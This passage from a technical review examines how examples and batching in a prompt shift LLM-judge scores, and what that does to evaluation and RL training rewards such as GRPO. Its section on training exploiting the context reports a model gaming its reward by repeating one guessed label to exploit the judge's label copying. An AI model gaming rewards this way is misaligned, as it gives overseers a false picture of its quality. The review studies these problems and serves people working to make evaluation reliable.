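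Don-Yehiya and colleagues also counted how often two models got different verdicts against the same opponent when the judge could distinguish slight wins and losses from clear ones. The verdicts differed on 45% of questions with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative choice. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting a small advantage, where one model does better on 55% of the questions where their verdicts differ, takes 617 such questions. With o3 as the opponent, the benchmark would need 1,372 questions to provide that many, nearly twice its actual size. A pilot with ten questions and a few models was enough to identify the least informative opponents.

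As models improve, an opponent of middling strength starts to lose every comparison, and replacing it means that new win rates can't be compared with old ones.

### What each format gives up

The choice of format depends mainly on which of these errors would do more damage:

| | Absolute rating | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shift all scores in the same direction | Order survives, but pass marks become misleading | Winner should survive |
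| Each answer has different examples | Order can reverse | Protected only if both answers share one prompt |
| Small difference in quality | Often hidden by a tie | Often detected |
| Difference in tone or length | Less influence | More influence |
| Level of quality | Reported, but dependent on context | Missing |

The last row matters most when both answers could be bad. Comparing two pieces of medical advice can identify the less dangerous one, but someone still has to decide whether to show it to a patient. Likewise, if every model in a tournament improved by the same amount, no win rate would change, and neither would a reward based only on wins within a group.

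A developer can recover some of this information by comparing each new answer with one that experts consider just good enough to pass, and passing the new answer if it wins. But choosing the example is again difficult, because two equally suitable borderline answers could lead to different verdicts on the same new answer.

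## What do these shifts do to rewards during training?

When a judge's scores serve as rewards, their absolute level often matters less than the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Many context effects therefore don't affect the model being trained, but those that do can make training favour a worse answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, a reward function scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check a calculation or run code, but it can't grade an essay, so developers often use an LLM judge for open-ended tasks. For example, in *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge answers yes or no for each criterion on a list, and the reward is the weighted share of yeses.

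### Why a common shift cancels

A reward of 7 means little by itself, because a mediocre answer to an easy prompt might earn it too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, therefore samples several answers to the same prompt, called rollouts, and compares their rewards. Each rollout with reward r gets an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

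The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It usually also includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

If the examples in the judge's prompt turn every score r into ar + b, where a is positive, the group mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a. Both a and b cancel out of the formula, apart from a tiny effect of the constant that most implementations add to the denominator. The table shows this for four rollouts, along with two cases in which the advantages do change.

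| Effect of the examples | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 7, 7, 8 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| All differences halve | 6.5, 7, 7, 7.5 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| All scores rise by 3, with a maximum of 10 | 9, 10, 10, 10 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Scores shift by +1, 0, 0 and −1.5 | 7, 7, 7, 6.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

When the scores hit the maximum, the best answer ties with the two middling ones, so the model learns only to avoid the worst. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave full marks to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. The judge itself was lenient, rather than made so by its examples, but examples that raise all scores could have the same effect. If every rollout in a group gets the same score, the judge's scores don't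 help rank them. The model trained with this judge solved 51.5% of coding problems. A model trained with a reward model that had learned to tell good reasoning from flawed reasoning on the same problem solved 54.9%.

In the last row of the table, the judge sees different examples with each rollout. The best answer now gets the lowest advantage, and the worst gets a positive one. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, they reverse the order of two answers one point apart about 8% of the time. For answers half a point apart, this rises to 24%.

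Random reversals of this kind mostly slow training down, because the better answer still scores higher on average. A systematic shift is more harmful. If a system retrieved the unscored examples most similar to each rollout, strong rollouts would tend to appear beside strong examples, and a judge prone to contrast would consistently mark them down.

### The same examples can still change the advantages

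If all rollouts share the same examples, range-frequency theory predicts that their order will survive, but not that their scores will all shift or stretch equally. Take four rollouts of quality 45, 55, 65 and 75, which the judge rates in separate prompts beside the same five unscored examples. With w = 0.5 and no prior context, the formula gives:

| Examples | Predicted scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
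| Mostly poor: 10, 20, 30, 40, 90 | 6.6, 7.1, 7.7, 8.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Mostly good: 10, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 3.9, 4.4, 5.9, 7.4 | −1.12, −0.71, 0.37, 1.45 |

The mostly good examples lower every score by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The advantages change much less, and none changes sign. The mostly good set gives the best rollout a slightly larger advantage because several of its examples fall between the rollouts and pull their scores further apart.

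Sharing examples therefore removes most of the problem for GRPO, and it is easy to do. Fu and colleagues generate their criteria once per prompt and store them for the whole group, and a developer could store examples the same way.

### Where a common shift or stretch survives

The level of the scores matters in pipelines that keep only answers at or above a fixed pass mark and train the model to imitate them. Suppose the pass mark is 7 and four answers score 6, 7, 7 and 8, so three pass. If the examples in the judge's prompt lower every score by 1, only the best answer passes, and if they raise every score by 1, all four do.

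GRPO doesn't prevent this if the developer first converts the scores to pass or fail. The original scores then give rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the worst answer has an advantage of −1.73. If the scores drop by one point, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the best answer has an advantage of +1.73. If the scores rise by one point, all the rewards are the same and the group has no effect.

Other training methods compare rewards with a baseline that several prompts share. Suppose two prompts each have four answers that deserve scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, but the examples lower all scores for the first prompt by 1 and raise all scores for the second by 1. The average over both prompts is 7, so after subtracting it, the best answer to the first prompt and the worst answer to the second both get 0. A learned baseline could correct for this if each prompt always had the same shift, but not if the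 judge's examples changed every time.

Many systems also add the judge's score to other rewards, such as one for brevity. A shift that affects all the judge's scores equally still cancels out, but stretching or shrinking the differences between them changes how much weight the judge has in the total. For example, if the judge scores four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the first gets a bonus of 1.5, the totals are 7.5, 7, 7 and 8, so the best answer still ranks first. If the examples halve the differences between the judge's scores, the totals become 8, 7, 7 and 7.5, and the worst answer ranks first. A method called GDPO avoids this by standardising each reward within the group before adding them.

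When a system multiplies rewards, shifting every judge score by the same amount can still change the ranking. Han and colleagues multiply the judge's score by a measure of how much the reasoning helps a second model solve the problem. Suppose one rollout scores 0.9 from the judge and 0.4 for helpfulness, while another scores 0.6 on both. Both products are 0.36. If examples in the prompt lower both judge scores by 0.3, the products become 0.24 and 0.18, so the first rollout now ranks higher.

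In preference training, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If the two answers in a pair were scored with different examples in the prompt, the worse one can get the higher score, and the model then learns to prefer it. This could easily happen if a developer changed the examples and then combined old scores with new ones.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This removes any shift common to all the scores in a group, but changes in their spread still affect the advantages. Scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 give advantages of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and halving the differences between the scores halves the advantages. If wide-ranging examples compress the scores for some prompts, those prompts will influence the model less, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model will be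 larger relative to their advantages.

In return, leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation keeps small errors small. With division, the squared advantages in a group of N rollouts add up to N unless all the rewards are equal. A group of equally good answers whose scores differ only because of their examples therefore gets as strong an update as a group with real differences. In the row with different examples for each rollout, the best answer gets an advantage of −1.73 with division but only −0.375 without it.

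In practice, Dr. GRPO has often done worse than GRPO. It scored lower on all four benchmarks in *RankBuffer* (2026) and in three of the four comparisons in *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). But Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently, and neither study tested how changes in the judge's examples affect the two methods.

### Examples that improve with the model

As a model improves, its answers may become better than all the examples in the judge's prompt. A developer could then replace the old examples with some of the model's recent answers. Range-frequency theory predicts that a given answer will then get a lower score than before, because it ranks lower among the new examples and lies closer to the bottom of their range.

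Suppose the original examples have qualities of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70, and the model's typical answer has a quality of 50. Training raises the typical answer to 65, and the new examples are also 15 points better than the old ones. With w = 0.5 and no prior context, the predicted scores are:

| Typical answer | Original examples | Refreshed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, quality 50 | 6.40 | 4.15 |
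| After training, quality 65 | 8.65 | 6.40 |

A developer who refreshed the examples would see an average reward of 6.4 throughout and might conclude that the model had learned nothing. A judge with its own standards would show part of the improvement. If the examples had a weight of 0.4 and the judge's rating of an answer without examples rose in proportion to quality, the average would rise by 0.8 points with refreshed examples and 1.7 with the original ones. These are predictions that no published training run seems to have tested with absolute ratings.

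The flat average doesn't have to harm training, because GRPO uses only the reward differences within each group. Refreshing the examples could even help. Under the basic formula, every rollout better than the original best example gets a 10, so the judge can no longer separate these rollouts. Better examples would give them different scores again.

These shifts make the reward curve harder to interpret. *REAL* (2026) notes that the standard derivation of the policy gradient, the calculation behind each update, assumes the reward doesn't depend on the model's parameters. When the examples come from the model itself, the reward depends on those parameters indirectly. Each update can still treat the current examples as fixed and favour answers that score well beside them, but new examples change the standard for a good score. To check for this, a developer can save some early answers and have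 the judge score them again later. If their scores have fallen, the average reward understates the model's progress.

*RankBuffer* is the closest published test of moving examples, although it uses ranks instead of absolute ratings. It trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts with eight rollouts each. For every prompt, the system kept a list of example answers ordered from worst to best. The judge placed each rollout on this list in a separate call, then compared any rollouts that landed between the same two examples. The complete ranking gave evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst rollout to +1 for the best.

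During training, a rollout that beat the best example became the new best. The system also added examples in crowded parts of the list and removed those that were no longer useful, and the average list grew from 4 examples to about 7.5. The original examples sank toward the bottom, while rollouts that had beaten the previous best example made up 71% of the top tenth of the scale after one pass through the prompts and 82% after four. The same answers therefore fell in rank as the model improved, but this doesn't show how an absolute score would have changed.

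The benefit of refreshing the list depended on where the first examples came from. These are average scores on four benchmarks:

| Source of the first examples | Refreshed throughout | Frozen after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| An existing set of ranked answers | 57.3 | 55.0 |
| The model's own early answers | 55.3 | 56.5 |

Without margins of error, differences this small could be due to chance. The judge did use the texts of the examples, because when it saw only their labels in order, the score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 82.8 to 51.9 with the first kind of list and from 79.5 to 54.5 with the second.

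The average of *RankBuffer*'s rewards can't show progress, because evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1 always average zero. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, which compares rollouts in tournaments, and they judge the model's progress on a separate benchmark instead. Another solution is to train on ranks but keep a record of the underlying scores. *GOPO* (2026), which also trains on ranked rewards, reports higher average rewards than GRPO throughout training, a difference that an average of the ranks couldn't have shown.

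### Ranking the rollouts together

If a judge ranks the rollouts against each other, it doesn't need a scale at all. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used this method to train a model that answers questions about images. A program first checks the final answers. The judge then sees all the rollouts with correct answers in one prompt and ranks their reasoning, with ties allowed. If there are K correct rollouts, each gets

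(number ranked below it + half the number tied with it) / (K − 1).

This is the frequency value from range-frequency theory. *RankBuffer*'s reward is the same quantity rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Both methods therefore set the range weight to zero, whatever the range weight in the judge's own scores. The size of the score differences no longer matters. In a group of four without ties, the best rollout gets an advantage of 1.34 whether it is far better than the second best or only slightly better.

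Jia and colleagues subtract the average from these values and add 1 for a correct answer, so the judge redistributes reward among the correct rollouts without changing their total. After training, 54.7% of the model's answers were correct and supported by their reasoning, compared with 52.3% when the judge scored each rollout separately and 47.4% when training used no judge. The exact formula for converting ranks into rewards made little difference, as the four they tried gave results between 53.2% and 54.7%.

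They also tested how stable the rewards were by scoring the same eight rollouts for each of 500 prompts four times. The average variance of a rollout's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with joint ranking. This measures how much the judge's results varied between runs on the same rollouts, so it doesn't show whether different neighbours would have changed a rollout's reward.

Some of the reduction may also come from how the rewards are built. Joint ranking fixes the judge's reward at zero for incorrect rollouts and for a correct rollout with no other correct rollouts to rank against, so these rewards add no variance. GRPO would also remove any difference in overall spread when it standardises the rewards. A fairer measure would compare the variance between runs with the variance between rollouts.

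Ranking rollouts in a single prompt doesn't guarantee that context affects them all equally, because each has its own position and different texts before it. Xie and Alanwar's judges changed many verdicts when only the order of a batch changed. Yang and colleagues try to reduce this effect by repeating a tournament up to eight times, shuffling the rollouts into new groups each time. In each round, the judge picks winners from small groups, and the winners get a point and advance.

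The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports and compared several kinds of reward. The table gives scores on a benchmark where the untrained model scored 32.1. The tournament averages cover the ten designs they tried.

| Reward | After one pass through the training data | After two |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on separate criteria | 42.8 | 41.2 |
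| Scores on separate criteria, standardised first (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten designs | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best of ten designs | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Early in training, the model did clearly better with comparisons than with absolute scores. By the end of the second pass, though, GDPO, which doesn't compare answers, had caught up with pairwise comparison, and the average tournament was only about a point ahead of both. The best tournament did better, but it was picked from ten using the test benchmark, which makes the method look stronger than it is. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge both in training and on the benchmark, so some of the gains may reflect its particular biases, a problem *RankBuffer* shares.

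Compute also affects the choice. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), the number of judge calls grows linearly with the number of rollouts when each is scored separately, but quadratically when they are compared in pairs. Eight rollouts need 8 separate scores or 28 comparisons, or 56 comparisons if each pair appears in both orders. Ranking all eight in one prompt takes a single call. *RankBuffer* nearly matched the best ranking method it tested while using less than half as many judge tokens.

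### When training exploits the context

A model can also learn to exploit a context effect as a shortcut to higher reward. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found such a shortcut while training a model to locate the first mistake in a piece of mathematical reasoning. They had no correct labels to train on, so they put about 13 solutions in one prompt, marked the steps as right or wrong according to the model's guesses, and gave a higher reward when the original version of the same language model assigned those marks a higher probability.

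Each solution served as a labeled example for those that followed. If the first few all had a mistake in step one, the original model became more likely to predict the same for the next. The model in training could therefore get a high reward by guessing the same position every time, whatever the solutions contained. The researchers observed this both for "the first step is wrong" and for "there are no mistakes". This is a form of label copying, except that the model in training chooses the labels and can learn to exploit the judge's tendency to repeat them.

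Penalizing the model for giving either of these answers to more than about three quarters of the solutions prevented the problem. The trained model then found mistakes more accurately than the original language model did when it scored solutions one at a time. After training, the model judges each solution separately, so neighbouring solutions can't affect the rewards it gives another model. The shortcut arose during the reward model's own training, and there is no direct evidence that a model learning from a judge's scores would find a similar one.

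### Why a worse judge may not train a worse model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested another kind of batching. Their judge decided whether a single answer met several criteria, either in one call per criterion or in one call for all of them. They used two judges to train two small models, which they tested on four benchmarks.

Batching reduced the judges' accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made ties between rewards in a group more common in seven settings, and groups with all rewards equal more common in all eight. But the effect on the trained models was small. Models trained with batched verdicts did better in 6 of 16 comparisons and scored 0.008 lower on average across all 16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average drop was about 0.012 with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 0.004 with the stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B.

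GRPO compares rewards among rollouts for the same prompt, which may explain part of this. Batching made the weaker judge more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially early and in the middle of the list. If all rollouts for a prompt have the same criteria in the same order, much of this extra leniency applies to the whole group and cancels in the comparison. It lowers the judge's accuracy but doesn't change which rollout scores higher, except when it creates ties.

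This explanation wouldn't apply as well to a batch of several rollouts. If the judge scored items early in the prompt more leniently, the earlier rollouts would get higher advantages because of their position.

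## Which ways of choosing and using examples reduce the shift?

The simplest way to stop examples from shifting scores is to leave them out, and they seem to help only a little when the judge is picking the best of several answers. Lail and Markham tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each question had one best answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 to 10 in a separate prompt, and a question counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than all the others.

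| Scored example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score per answer | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Poor answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

One example added about one or two points. A poor answer helped slightly more than a good one, and an example from another category helped as much as a good one from the same category. The margin of error is about two points, so these differences are weak evidence. With eight scores per answer, the examples made no clear difference.

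This kind of accuracy doesn't show whether score levels stay the same, because the judge scored all four answers to a question with the same example. If the example lowered all four scores equally, the judge would still pick the same winner.

Examples can also make judges worse. In *CLIN* (2026), judges rated the creativity of short Persian literary texts, and adding examples with human scores generally lowered the judges' agreement with people.

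Song, Zheng and Luo (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help Long-Context LLM Judges?*, gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples while it scored answers to school mathematics problems. Without examples, two runs disagreed on nearly half the scores. Adding more examples with written explanations improved agreement, but adding examples without explanations hardly changed it. GPT-4o wrote the explanations and also compared the judgments, rating the new ones better, so the evidence for consistency is stronger than the evidence for quality. Most judges probably need far fewer examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number from 0 to 15 on five datasets and found little change beyond three to five examples in most cases.

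### One target per prompt, one set of examples

Scoring each target in its own prompt removes the influence of the other targets and their scores. It also loses the token savings of batching and sometimes reduces accuracy, since Rilke and Sliwka's judge rated job applications more accurately in groups of five. If the prompt also has no examples, scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale and often tie, as *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found.

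A developer can show the judge the same examples in the same order with every answer it scores. The main alternative is to retrieve the examples most similar to each answer, a strategy that *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) compares with others. Retrieved examples may be more relevant, but they give every answer a different context, which can change which of two answers scores higher.

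A compromise is to use one fixed set of examples for each question. In a study cited in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), McKechnie and others tested how well a small Llama model judged the relevance of documents. They recommended using many examples, all from the same query as the target, whereas Lail and Markham found no advantage in matching the category. The drawback, as with Lail and Markham's examples, is that a pass mark is less reliable across questions.

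Freezing the examples makes scores more comparable without making them correct. If the examples are badly chosen, every score suffers.

### Spreading examples over the scale

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) shows how large that error can be. Its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw four examples with verdicts, then decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks throughout and changed only the examples.

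| Verdicts in the examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Mostly positive examples raised acceptance far above the human level, as expected if the judge copies labels, but mostly negative ones didn't lower it. The researchers suggest that the judge was already biased toward "yes". That is hard to reconcile with the NExT-QA results, where the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did when its examples were balanced. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples was mostly positive, and it also had a different mix of question types.

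Balancing the examples corrected the judge's acceptance rate but not its individual verdicts. On NExT-QA, the judge disagreed with the human consensus on 82 and 69 of the 200 answers when given the two balanced sets, and on 73 when given the mostly positive set. With balanced examples, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out in the acceptance rate.

Spreading examples across the range of scores also helped on a rating scale. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) had Llama models score interview answers. With one low-scoring, one medium and one high-scoring example, agreement with human scores on one question rose from 0.215 to 0.363, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. High-scoring examples alone reinforced the models' tendency to overrate, and low-scoring ones alone didn't show what a top answer looked like. With four or more examples, the models'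 scores leaned toward the score of the last example. A mixed set was also the best of three sets in *CLIN*, but it was no better than no examples.

Range-frequency theory gives another reason to spread the examples evenly. If they have qualities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a target of quality 60 has a range value of 0.625 and a frequency value of 0.6, so its predicted score on a 1–10 scale is between 6.4 and 6.6 whatever the range weight. With examples of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, the range value is the same but the frequency value rises to 0.8, so the predicted score could be from 6.6 to 8.2, depending on the range weight.

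### Averaging over several sets

Even balanced sets can give different results, as the two in the table did on MSVD-QA. With a single example in the prompt, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five random draws. Some of the spread may come from the answers, because the model that generated them was given the examples too. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws.

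Reordering one set is cheaper to organise, and order can matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the order of four examples could move a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54% to 93%. But every order contains the same texts and labels, so any error from those remains. Suppose the choice of examples and their order each add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the developer can afford eight calls per target:

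| Eight calls spent on | Remaining error from the examples (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| The same prompt | √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 |
| Eight orders of one set | √(0.25 + 0.25/8) = 0.53 |
| Eight sets, one order each | √(0.25/8 + 0.25/8) = 0.25 |

Lail and Markham's averaging corresponds to the top row and reduces only the random variation between runs. Voting over different orders has the same limit for batches, and it left more than half of the disagreements that Xie and Alanwar found.

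When scores are averaged over eight sets of examples, all targets should get the same eight sets. Averaging can't remove an error that the sets share, such as too many excellent examples. It also costs more than repeating one prompt. Lail and Markham got eight scores from one prompt for only five times the cost of one score, because the provider charged for the input once. Eight different prompts would cost about eight times as much.

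### A rubric in place of examples

A written rubric describes what earns each score without adding another answer that could cause contrast. Even a one-sentence rubric can help. Lail and Markham added a criterion for each category of question, such as checking whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one score per answer and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight, at almost no extra cost. Adding a scored example as well gave 82.6% with eight scores, which was no better than the criterion alone.

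In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small and large judges gave exam answers nearly the same scores when they had a rubric. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, so the result may not apply to essays, which have no single right answer. The finding fits Li and colleagues' advice to include a full-mark reference answer where one exists.

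Rubrics also have order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the score descriptions changed the top-rated answer on 15–41% of prompts. The proposed remedy is to run the judge several times, with each score appearing equally often in each position. Telling a judge to disregard the context probably won't be enough, since such a warning didn't remove the effect of bare scores.

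### Dividing out the prompt's preferences

Statistical correction leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the judge's output. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, measures which labels a prompt favours by replacing the target with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". Let p(y | x, C) be the probability of label y for target x, where C is the rest of the prompt, including the examples. The method picks the label with the highest value of

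p(y | x, C) / p(y | N/A, C).

| Label | Probability for the target | Probability for "N/A" | Ratio | Ratio rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Fair | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| Good | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

The judge would have chosen "good", but this prompt biases it towards "good" even when there is no answer to judge, so the correction changes the label to "fair". On GPT-2 and GPT-3, this correction method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

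"N/A" isn't always neutral, though. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that correcting with it biased GPT-J, an open model, toward the positive label in sentiment tasks. They used random words from the texts being classified instead. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, used whole texts, replacing the "N/A" probability with the average over M real targets:

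p̄(y | C) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x<sub>i</sub>, C)

This needs no extra calls, and it gave the best average results on 13 classification tasks with two PaLM 2 models.

For a judge, however, batch calibration can create a contrast effect of its own. Suppose the average probabilities of "poor", "fair" and "good" in a batch are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 because most of the answers really are good. Dividing a target's probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 by these averages gives 0.5, 1.25 and 1, so its label drops from "good" to "fair". It might have kept its label in a batch with an even mix of good and bad answers. A developer could avoid this by computing the averages once, on a fixed set of texts whose quality is evenly spread.

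Both methods can also miss the contrast that examples cause. They multiply each label's probability by a factor that is the same for every target. This suits a judge that copies a label regardless of the answer, but contrast depends on the target. In the theory's worked example, mostly good examples lower a middling answer's score by 2.7 points and leave the best and worst answers' scores unchanged. "N/A" has no quality to compare with the examples, so scoring it can't reveal this pattern.

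Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, make the limitation precise. They compare each label with a reference label using log-odds:

correct log-odds = model's log-odds + shift that depends on the label + shift that depends on the target

Dividing out label probabilities corrects only the label's shift. One proposed method also multiplies the model's log-odds by a learned factor, which can correct exaggerated or even reversed differences between targets. But it still gives two targets with the same log-odds the same correction, even if the examples affected them differently.

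A model may also favour certain scores regardless of its examples. 安里, 小田 and colleagues (2026), in *LLMにおけるスコアリングバイアスの緩和* ("Mitigating scoring bias in LLMs"), measured this by asking five open models for random whole numbers. Each model strongly favoured some numbers, so the researchers lowered the probability of those numbers and raised that of the others. With this adjustment, the rank correlation between the models' ratings of answer helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, and human ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.26 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B, but stayed at 0.43 for Qwen2.5 14B. With only 208 answers, neither increase was statistically significant. Contextual calibration did about as well overall.

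The prompts in that study contained no examples, and a preference measured with random numbers can't reflect examples that a developer adds later. Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration for their yes/no judge but didn't test it. All these corrections need the probability of each label or score, which some providers don't supply. They are less suited to judges that write a critique before scoring, because the critique largely determines the score.

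### Checking for drift

Whenever the examples change, a developer can rescore a fixed set of texts. Because the texts are the same, any shift in their scores beyond random variation must come from the judge or its prompt.

Suppose five check texts scored 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 with the old examples and 3.4, 4.2, 5.0, 5.8 and 6.6 with the new ones. A straight line maps the new scores back:

old score = 1.25 × new score − 0.25

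An answer that now scores 5.4 would have scored 6.5 before, and a pass mark of 7 on the old scale becomes 5.8 on the new one.

A straight line works less well for contrast. The next table shows what range-frequency theory predicts when mostly good examples (10, 60, 70, 80, 90) replace mostly poor ones (10, 20, 30, 40, 90), with w = 0.5 and no prior context.

| Quality of check text | Old examples | New examples | New score mapped back with the best-fitting line |
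|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 35 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 55 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 75 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| 85 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 |

The line restores the average, but the middle text is still 1.5 points too low and the worst is 1.4 too high. A curve through the check texts' scores would fix both errors, because the texts are still in the same order. If the order had changed, no mapping of scores could restore it.

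Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that mapping has similar limits when a new version of the judge model replaces the old one. A single mapping corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual texts' scores shifted. They recommend mapping scores only if the texts keep the same order, and rescoring everything if they don't. They advise against using a new judge that barely distinguishes between texts, such as a version of Mistral Small that gave 93% of research proposals the same score.

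Their check takes about 200 calls. If repeated scores of one text have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, scoring 20 texts once before and once after a change measures the average shift with a standard error of 0.25 points. With 100 texts, the standard error falls to 0.11 points. The texts should resemble the answers the judge normally sees. A new Gemma model looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the check texts, half of which the researchers had built for the purpose, but 0.11 standard deviations stricter on ordinary proposals.

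Check texts with human scores can also help explain why average scores fall during everyday use. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a monitor of this kind correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs after a change to a stricter scoring prompt. The statistical test has to allow for repeated checking, because an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, gave false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

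### Remedies for each use

Pairwise judging is another option for ranking, with the drawbacks already described. For absolute ratings, the main choices are:

| Use | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Add a short criterion and average several scores per answer | Experiment, on choosing the best of four answers |
| Ranking models | Average over several example sets, the same ones for every model | Inference from differences between sets |
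| Accepting outputs | Balance the verdicts or scores in the examples | Experiment, mainly with small Llama judges |
| Accepting outputs | Rescore check texts after a change and adjust the pass mark | Experiment for detecting changes of model or instructions; inference for new examples |
| Training reward | Use the same examples for all rollouts of a prompt | Inference from the GRPO formula |
| Training reward | Score each rollout in a separate prompt | Inference from experiments with batches |
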